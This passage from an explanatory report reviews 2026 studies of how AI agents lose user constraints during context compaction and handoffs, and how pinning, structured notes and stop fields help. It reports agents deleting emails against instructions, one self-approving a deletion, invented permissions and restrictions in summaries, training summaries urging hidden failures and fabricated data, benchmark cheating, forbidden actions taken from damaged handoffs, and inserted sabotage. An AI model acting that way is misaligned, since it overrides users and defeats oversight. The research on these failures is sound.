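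The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. That number fell to 13 when the scripted user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction.

The constraint survived in the summary in 25 sessions and was missing in 75. The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 (8%) and 28 of the 75 (37%), which suggests the missing constraint was the main cause. However, the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued in five ways, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with 100 independent sessions. The agent had also read more of the inbox by the time its context was compacted, and might have become more likely to delete something anyway.

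The 13 sessions with a reminder show that an agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In one session, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete command, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How many constraints survive

For a broader test, called ConPact, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, such as not sending emails on the user's behalf, using metric units, and searching the web before answering. They inserted these one at a time into 50 long histories from each of three settings (chat, tasks with software tools, and web research). The constraint normally came in the user's first message and began "For the rest of this session." GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and agreed with a human reader on all 50 summaries both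 checked.

The compactors kept 17% of the constraints on average, but results varied widely by method. Two compactors shortened the history without summarizing it, for instance by keeping only the last five turns, and kept almost none of the constraints. Among the compactors that wrote summaries, the open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B) kept about 9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%.

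| Constraints kept (%) | Tools | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Anthropic's summarization prompt is a general request for anything helpful, such as the state of the work and the next steps. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, also has a heading for constraints and preferences. That heading helped in tool-use and research tasks but not in chat. Each chat history combined about 128 separate conversations, so the first message had little to do with most of what followed. Real chats may be easier. GPT-5.4-mini's histories were about twice as long as the other models', so its results aren't strictly comparable with theirs.

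Users tend to state their constraints at the start, where they are most likely to be lost. With the Pi prompt and tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. When the history was half as long, it kept 59% of those from the first message. Wording mattered less than position. With Anthropic's prompt, the same model kept 9% of plainly worded constraints and 24% of those that the user called important and said would last all session. Repeating a constraint also helped, but the benefit leveled off after about 30 repetitions.

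### Effective retention

A constraint in a summary is useful only if the agent follows it. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a model each summary and a new request, and asked it to choose between a response that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. A model can also choose the obedient response by luck or habit, so they corrected for this with a measure called *effective retention*:

effective retention = (*C* − *B*)/(*U* − *B*).

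*C* is how often the model follows the constraint after compaction, *B* is how often it does so if nobody stated the constraint, and *U* is how often it does so if the constraint is repeated right after the summary. The result is 0 if compaction eliminates the constraint's effect and 1 if it preserves all of it.

For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt and tool-use histories, *C* was 58.5%, *B* was 46.1% and *U* was 98.3%. Effective retention was (58.5 − 46.1)/(98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4/52.2, or about 24%. The model complied in more than half of the cases, but it also complied in nearly half when it never received the constraint.

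When the model had the full history, including the constraint, it followed the constraint only 65.1% of the time. In this test, a short summary followed by a reminder worked much better than avoiding compaction. The harm from compaction was clearer when the model could write freely and use tools. On six of the constraints, it complied 73.4% of the time with the full history and 31.8% with the summary.

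### Larger models on longer tasks

Most of ConPact's compactors were small models, and its histories were written in advance. Salle and colleagues instead let larger models work for hours on difficult benchmark tasks, such as reproducing machine learning papers and rebuilding a program without its source code. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose windows hold about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on the paper task at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but 0.38 at 160,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview seldom filled enough of its window to show whether compaction affected its scores. The study had only a few tasks per benchmark and two runs of each, so it could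 have missed small effects.

The summaries lost rules even when scores did not drop. The program-building task had three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original program. On average, the first summary in a run lacked about one of the three and the tenth lacked about two, although the model was prompted to include constraints that should persist. Each summary built on the previous one, so a missing rule was unlikely to return, much as facts disappeared along the chains of spoken handovers described earlier.

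On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. Opus also needed far fewer compactions, so some of the apparent decline between the first summary and the tenth is probably due to the later summaries coming from a different mix of models.

Salle and colleagues did not find that losing the rules led to cheating. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. The cheating may instead explain the omission, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to write it down.

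### Why rules go first

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but about six times that share of the instructions about how to work (35.9%) and the limits on what to touch (36.8%).

The 81% is not directly comparable with ConPact's 17%. These users gave instructions about the work at hand, while ConPact mostly inserted unrelated ones at the start of a very long history. The sessions also came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on stronger models than most of those in ConPact. The 17% is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a current coding agent forgets its user's instructions. Even so, losing a third of the limits is serious if one of them is "do not touch the customer database."

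An agent can still score well on a benchmark after a poor summary because most of its progress is in files. If the summary omits the finished login page, the agent can find it in the folder. But a rule such as "do not use the internet" may exist only in the conversation, and the agent can't learn it from the code. Benchmarks that grade only the finished product will usually miss this loss.

Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries favor specifications because the model writing them concentrates on what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a rule about how to work. This is still a hypothesis, though it also fits Yue's case, where the agent kept a list of emails to save but not the instruction to wait.

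### Permissions and rules that nobody gave

A summary can also contain a rule or permission that was never given or has since been withdrawn. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open-weight models simulated office tasks in which a separate record showed exactly which actions needed approval. In one task, someone approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. With that summary, the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any run.

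On one set of tasks, false permissions appeared in 0.1% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3% of those by gpt-oss-20b. Invented restrictions, such as a requirement to get approval for an action that needed none, appeared in 1.2% and 2.4%, respectively. These rates may be too low, because Chu's AI readers checked only summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

The false permissions seem to have contributed to unauthorized actions. In two sets of tests combined, replacing them reduced the number of runs with an unauthorized action from 24 to 7 out of 120, and agents given the full history took no unauthorized actions. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

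The evidence on invented restrictions is weaker. In the test Chu had planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the restriction and 119 of 148 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Many of the invented restrictions seem to have come from a vague line in the agents' standing instructions: "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. But the new sentence could discourage agents from asking about any approval requirements that aren't written down.

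Chu also describes two reports from OpenAI about summaries its models wrote during training. In one case, an agent obeyed restrictions it had invented before compaction. In others, the summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading later reduced the rate.

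None of these three studies tested the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The large difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that better models may keep more rules. But a high score on long tasks would not be enough to show that a model keeps its rules, because GPT-5.4 scored well while losing more than half of them.

### Ways to keep the rules

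The software can put off a summary by *pruning*, which means removing old tool output, such as long file listings, and leaving a note of the command that produced it. In Salle and colleagues' tests, pruning left scores on the paper task about the same. Pruning doesn't change the user's messages, but the context window still fills eventually, and the software then has to write a summary.

Saving the full history to a file before each compaction keeps all of it recoverable. This did not raise scores, and on the paper task it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. It may also do little to help agents follow rules, because an agent that doesn't know a rule existed has no reason to search for it.

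Another option is to tell the summarizer to preserve every lasting constraint. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence with this instruction to Anthropic's prompt, the share of constraints kept in the chat setting rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The summarizer still had to pick the constraint out of about 100,000 tokens.

*Pinning* avoids that search by storing constraints separately from the summary. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting instruction to a list, which the software adds after every summary. The list kept 90% of constraints in chat, 94% with tools and 95% in research. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

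Those figures are for constraints explicitly stated to apply to the whole session. Real users may just say "careful with the March folder." The list also did worst with constraints on actions, such as waiting for approval, and kept 88% of them. The version in the study only adds rules, so if Nadia approves the deletions, her old instruction stays on the list, and a later summary might omit her approval. A practical version would have to remove rules that the user has lifted.

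A user can write a rule in a file that the agent reloads after compaction. Yue's agent saved a rule this way after the deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

Software can also keep everything the user has written, word for word. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a way to do this without a summarizing model. The agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action. When space runs short, the software removes old actions first, because their results are already in files. In one session, an agent completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. The method depends on the agent labeling its work correctly, and frequent changes to the context can make the model more expensive to run. The user's messages should take up little space in most agent work. In ConPact's tool-use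 histories, only about nine of every 120 turns came from the user, compared with half in chat.

None of these methods ensures that the agent obeys a rule that is still in its context. In the inbox experiment, the agent could use the delete command without anyone's approval, and did so in 13 of 100 sessions just after a reminder. Nadia could instead have the software block deletions until she presses a button, so that her instruction would no longer depend on the summary. This works only for rules that software can check, and software can't easily tell whether an agent has been careful with the March folder.

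## Handing work between AI agents and back to people

An AI agent reviews a request to send a vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. It correctly reports that company policy requires a security review first and that nobody has approved the summary. The handoff to the next agent still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that someone will complete later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

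The case comes from an experiment by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. Unlike the night shift on Piper Alpha, which never learned that the safety valve was gone, the second agent has the relevant fact, but the handoff has changed what that fact requires it to do. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish mentioning a condition from keeping it binding. A handoff keeps the approval binding only if the next agent can tell that it must not send the summary until someone with authority approves it. Searching for the word "approval" would not show whether a handoff does this, because the word can appear even when the requirement has been lost.

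### How a requirement becomes a remark

Each test included an office request, an unmet condition, and a list of possible actions, some of them forbidden. A reviewing agent saw everything and correctly identified the condition in all 1,296 runs. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executing agent read the handoff, but not the full policy, and chose an action.

| How the handoff treated the condition | No longer binding (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
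|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0 | 0 |
| Left responsibility for it to someone later | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Repeatedly described the action as low-risk | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8 | 0 |

Repeated compression damaged more handoffs than deferred responsibility did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This may be because a handoff also counted as damaged if it lost other details, such as the safe alternative, and an agent that lacks the alternative can still refuse to send the summary.

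These percentages don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers added pressures such as deadlines. They also told the executing agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop merely because of a caveat. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 58.3% of runs in its reasoning mode.

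### Repairing the handoff

The researchers next took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two executing agents. The agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of the 128 runs. The researchers then restored four fields, which in the vendor case would be:

- *stop status*: do not send the summary;
- *prerequisite*: the security review must approve it;
- *responsible authority*: the person who can give that approval;
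- *fallback*: request approval.

Forbidden actions fell to 0%, and the agent recognized the condition as a reason to stop in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%.

The repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the fallback, so the better recommendation may explain part of the improvement. But restoring everything except the fallback also reduced forbidden actions to zero. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the prerequisite (the missing approval) reduced them only to 73.4%.

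A different remedy was to leave the 64 handoffs unchanged and instruct the executing agent to check for authorization. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. Judged only by the final action, this remedy would seem almost completely successful. But a third agent that later received the same handoff without the instruction to check might send the summary.

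### Short questions between agents

A receiving agent may not know that it should ask anything, so Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small language model that reads each message between two agents and decides whether to ask one of them a brief question. They based it on 824 logs of agents working together, in which they found four kinds of error. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Example | Share of errors (%) | Settled by one question (%) |
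|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | A price arrives without its currency | 29.1 | 82.5 |
| Referential drift | Two agents use "the report" for different files | 27.3 | 58.3 |
| Signal corruption | One agent passes on a wrong total as fact | 36.8 | 75.4 |
| Capability gap | A writing agent gets a statistics problem | 6.8 | 49.5 |

"Settled" here means that AgentAsk classified another question as unnecessary, so the answer could still have been wrong. The accuracy of the finished work is better evidence. Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing systems of cooperating agents and tested them on math, general knowledge and programming. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points, from about 79 out of 100. They rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points when GPT-5 asked the questions instead. In one comparison on math problems, GPT-5 made the system 29% slower and 34% more expensive, while AgentAsk made it 8%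 slower and 5% more expensive.

Asking another agent takes less time than interrupting a user, since the agent can answer within seconds. But the agents doing the work in the AgentAsk experiment ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and solved short problems that had known answers and didn't involve permissions. In the vendor case, the useful question would be "Who decided that the approval is a formality?", and the experiment doesn't show whether AgentAsk would generate it.

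### How much to write down

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested handoff notes more directly. They interrupted a coding agent at up to three points in each of 75 programming tasks. At each point, they froze the files and handed them to a successor in four ways: alone, with the first agent's full log, with a free-form summary, or with a structured note. The note had set fields for the files changed, test results, remaining doubts, changes that might need undoing, and what to check. The successors were three open-weight models.

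| The successor received | Typical opening prompt (characters) | Qwen solved (%) | Gemma solved (%) | Devstral solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 | 46.4 | 42.5 | 34.3 |
| Files and full log | 87,000 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Files and summary | 9,800 | 51.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| Files and structured note | 10,000 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 44.8 |

The clearest benefit was less repeated work. The full log cut the typical number of recorded actions and results by 57% to 59%, and the two kinds of note cut it by 20% to 46%. Gains in solved tasks were smaller, and for Qwen and Gemma the gains from notes could be due to chance. The structured note did about as well as the free-form summary.

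Structure helped more in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), where successors had to continue conversations, customer orders and progress reports while respecting earlier decisions. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 42.8% of tasks with a prose summary, 52.1% with a structured record of about the same length, and 57.9% with the full history. This advantage depends on the scoring criteria. When successors also had to report an order's status in a particular field, five of the six models did worse with the structured record than with just the latest messages, though most of those differences could be due to chance.

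Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 stayed far below the 85.3% it reached when researchers gave it the correct current state directly. An agent may have every relevant message and still fail to work out the current state. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when agents returned to their own unfinished work. The success rates of seven coding agents fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points when they had to work on four other tasks in between, even though the files for each task stayed exactly as the agent had left them. Software that picked out the relevant history and kept a short summary of each task raised success rates by 5.5 to 15.5 points on the models tested.

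Longer notes are not always better. Many programmers keep a *context file* in a project, with instructions and background for any agent that works there. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files on 438 tasks. Model-written files slightly lowered the success rate and developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points, but both differences could have been due to chance. Model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23% on average, and developer-written files by up to 19%.

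The agents did follow the instructions. They used one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. But overviews of the project did not help them find the right files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the project's other documentation doesn't already give.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a later experiment with two newer agents, also found that the files had no measurable effect on success. Agents that narrowly failed had usually made a programming mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. But in one project, a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes seems to have saved time. Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. That comparison covers only five tasks, and the whole study had 17, too few to rule out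 a moderate effect on success.

These results apply to handoffs only indirectly, because context files describe a project in general and a handoff note describes one unfinished job. They suggest leaving out whatever the successor can easily look up. A note is more useful for things the files don't show, such as a failed attempt, a decision and its reason, or a limit set by the user. Tests of finished code would also not measure the value of a line such as "do not contact the customer."

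A note can also pass on mistakes. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes teams of agents that investigate security alerts over hundreds of steps. The agents share a journal of decisions, findings and open questions, a review that scores each finding, and a timeline built from the credible ones, but not their message history. The reviewing agent rated slightly over a quarter of 170,000 findings less than plausible. Without the review, later agents might have treated those findings as facts. The reviewer is itself a language model, though, and Slack doesn't report how often it was wrong.

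### Teams that work with agents

A related problem in projects shared by people and agents is that an agent may act on a file that no longer reflects what the team wants. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) looks at three settings.

The first was a small scientific team working with biological data. The researchers followed four of its members from March to June 2026, using interviews, observed working sessions and some chat transcripts. The team kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared repository that agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team questions one at a time, and three people gave three different answers to one of them. These sessions helped the team agree, but much of the discussion never reached the agent or the written specification. When a colleague with different expertise took over,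 the files often showed what the agent had done but not why.

The second was a machine learning research team. Seven of its members took part in a workshop and interviews. The team relied on regular meetings to stay aligned. Between meetings, people who thought they were pursuing the same goal could have slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what counted as success, and they often didn't notice until the next meeting. Members said agents widened these differences by producing more than any one person could follow.

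The third was the researchers' own workspace, which held goals, specifications, agent instructions and 186 meeting transcripts. Agents consulted the written goals first, but the team often didn't update those files as its intentions kept developing in conversation.

Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle of building, acting, drifting and rebuilding. For example, a team agrees on the purpose of a client meeting and writes it in a file (build). An agent makes slides from the file (act). Over the next week, the team changes its mind while revising the slides, but nobody edits the file (drift). Before anyone uses the file for the next meeting, the team has to decide whether it still applies (rebuild).

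They would stop to rebuild common ground when someone is about to rely on a file that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread. Handoffs and returns to earlier work are clear examples. They don't recommend doing this after every small difference, and some differences are useful.

This resembles the updating and repair that Klein and colleagues saw in human teams. The new difficulty is that an agent can finish a large amount of work toward an outdated goal before anyone checks it. The evidence is thin. Two of the studies were small, the third was about the researchers themselves, and AI helped with the analysis. None tested whether following the cycle prevents errors.

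### Coming back after hours away

A person who leaves an agent working comes back to a task that has changed, whereas a nurse who stops to answer the phone can expect to find her syringe much as she left it.

*Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to make a worksheet program keep line breaks in both the on-screen preview and the exported PDF. An hour later, the agent reports that it is done, but it has fixed only the preview. To continue, the person has to remember the request, see what changed, and decide what to tell the agent next. A status label may not help, since one in the researchers' own software still read "working" after the agent had finished. *Calm Agent* (2026) adds that the screen should show which actions are available and whether the agent needs anything from the user.

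Reading everything the agent wrote is rarely practical. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. At 40 tokens a second, three hours of continuous output would take almost 23 hours to read. Agents spend some time waiting for other software, so the real figure is lower, but the user still needs a summary or some way to choose what to check.

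Long and colleagues tested such help with 16 developers, who supervised several coding agents at once, with and without a tool. The tool helped them plan the work, kept a log for each agent, and showed a dashboard with summaries and requests for input. With it, the developers completed tasks 63% faster and found it easier to resume their work. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks were short, so the study doesn't show how people manage after several hours away.

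Keeping up with an agent is also different from checking its work. In another study that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. A mistake may be easier to find than sabotage, but if an agent wrongly concludes that it has fixed the PDF, its summary will report the PDF as fixed. The summary should therefore link to something the person can check, such as the changed files or a sample PDF.

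Hapuarachchi and Edwards plan to test whether giving each project its own virtual room helps people resume work correctly, compared with a list of named sessions or a flat layout. They will count a return as correct only if the person remembers the original request, can describe what the agent did in the meantime, and chooses a sensible next instruction. This test is a better measure than speed, because someone who believes an agent's false report that it has finished can resume very quickly. They have no results yet.

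### An I-PASS note for agent work

The I-PASS handoff protocol can be adapted to agents, though its benefits for patients are clearer in its developers' studies than in later trials. Suppose Nadia's agent has copied most of her old videos to the archive when the archive fills up. She needs space for tonight's backup, but the agent still must not delete anything until she confirms. It could leave this note for Nadia and for any agent that takes over.

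| Element | Example | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | "Needs Nadia's decision by 6 p.m. No files lost." | Mostly analogy. The dashboard that Long and colleagues tested flagged requests for input, but only as part of a larger tool. |
| Patient summary | "Goal: free space for tonight's backup. Copied 412 of 640 videos. All originals are still on the drive. The archive filled up at 2:10 p.m. Log and file list attached." | Tested. Notes reduced repeated work between coding agents, with smaller and less certain gains in success. |
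| Action list | "Nadia: buy archive space, or confirm that we can delete the 412 copied originals. Next agent: copy the other 228 when there is room." | Tested only as part of longer notes. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "STOP: delete nothing. Nadia has not confirmed, and only she can. Until then, leave the originals in place and ask her. If she hasn't replied by 6, tell her the backup will fail." | The four fields of the stop rule worked in synthetic tasks. The plan for 6 p.m. rests on analogy. |
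| Synthesis by receiver | "Before you act, say what you will do first and what you must not do." | Analogy. AgentAsk tested questions from a third model, not a summary by the receiver. |

The severity line mainly helps Nadia, who may return to six agents and needs to know which to look at first. The action list matters more to a successor. *Do Not Restart* (2026) points out that a successor inherits finished work to preserve and open work to complete. If the successor decides for itself what remains, nobody can easily see what it has left out.

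The receiver should check some lines of a handoff note and obey others. KC and Budathoki told successors to regard notes as historical evidence and to check the files, which is sensible for a claim such as "copied 412 videos." Software can also fill in such counts from its logs, so that they don't depend on what the agent believes. But the next agent should obey the rule against deleting until Nadia lifts it, even if it sees a good reason not to.

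When Nadia is the receiver, she gives the summary that ends an I-PASS handoff, and the agent checks it. If she says, "The videos are all archived, so delete the originals," the agent should answer that 228 of them have no copy yet. I-PASS gives the outgoing doctor the same chance to correct a colleague, but no study has tested it on people returning to agents.

Hospital evidence may also apply poorly to agents because an agent can pass on its full record, whereas a doctor can't pass on everything they remember from a day. The next agent can read that record in seconds, although the experiments above show that it may still miss what matters. Researchers can also test agents' handoffs in a way that no hospital could. They can freeze Nadia's task at 2:10 p.m., remove one element from the note, run the same handoff 100 times, and count how often the next agent deletes something.

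A new agent may know only what someone has written down about the job. A nurse starting a night shift already knows the ward and can phone the day nurse at home, but an agent can't question its predecessor if the software has discarded that agent's context. The handoff note therefore has to include things the first agent learned along the way and might think too obvious to mention, such as the fact that the videos in the March folder are the only copies.
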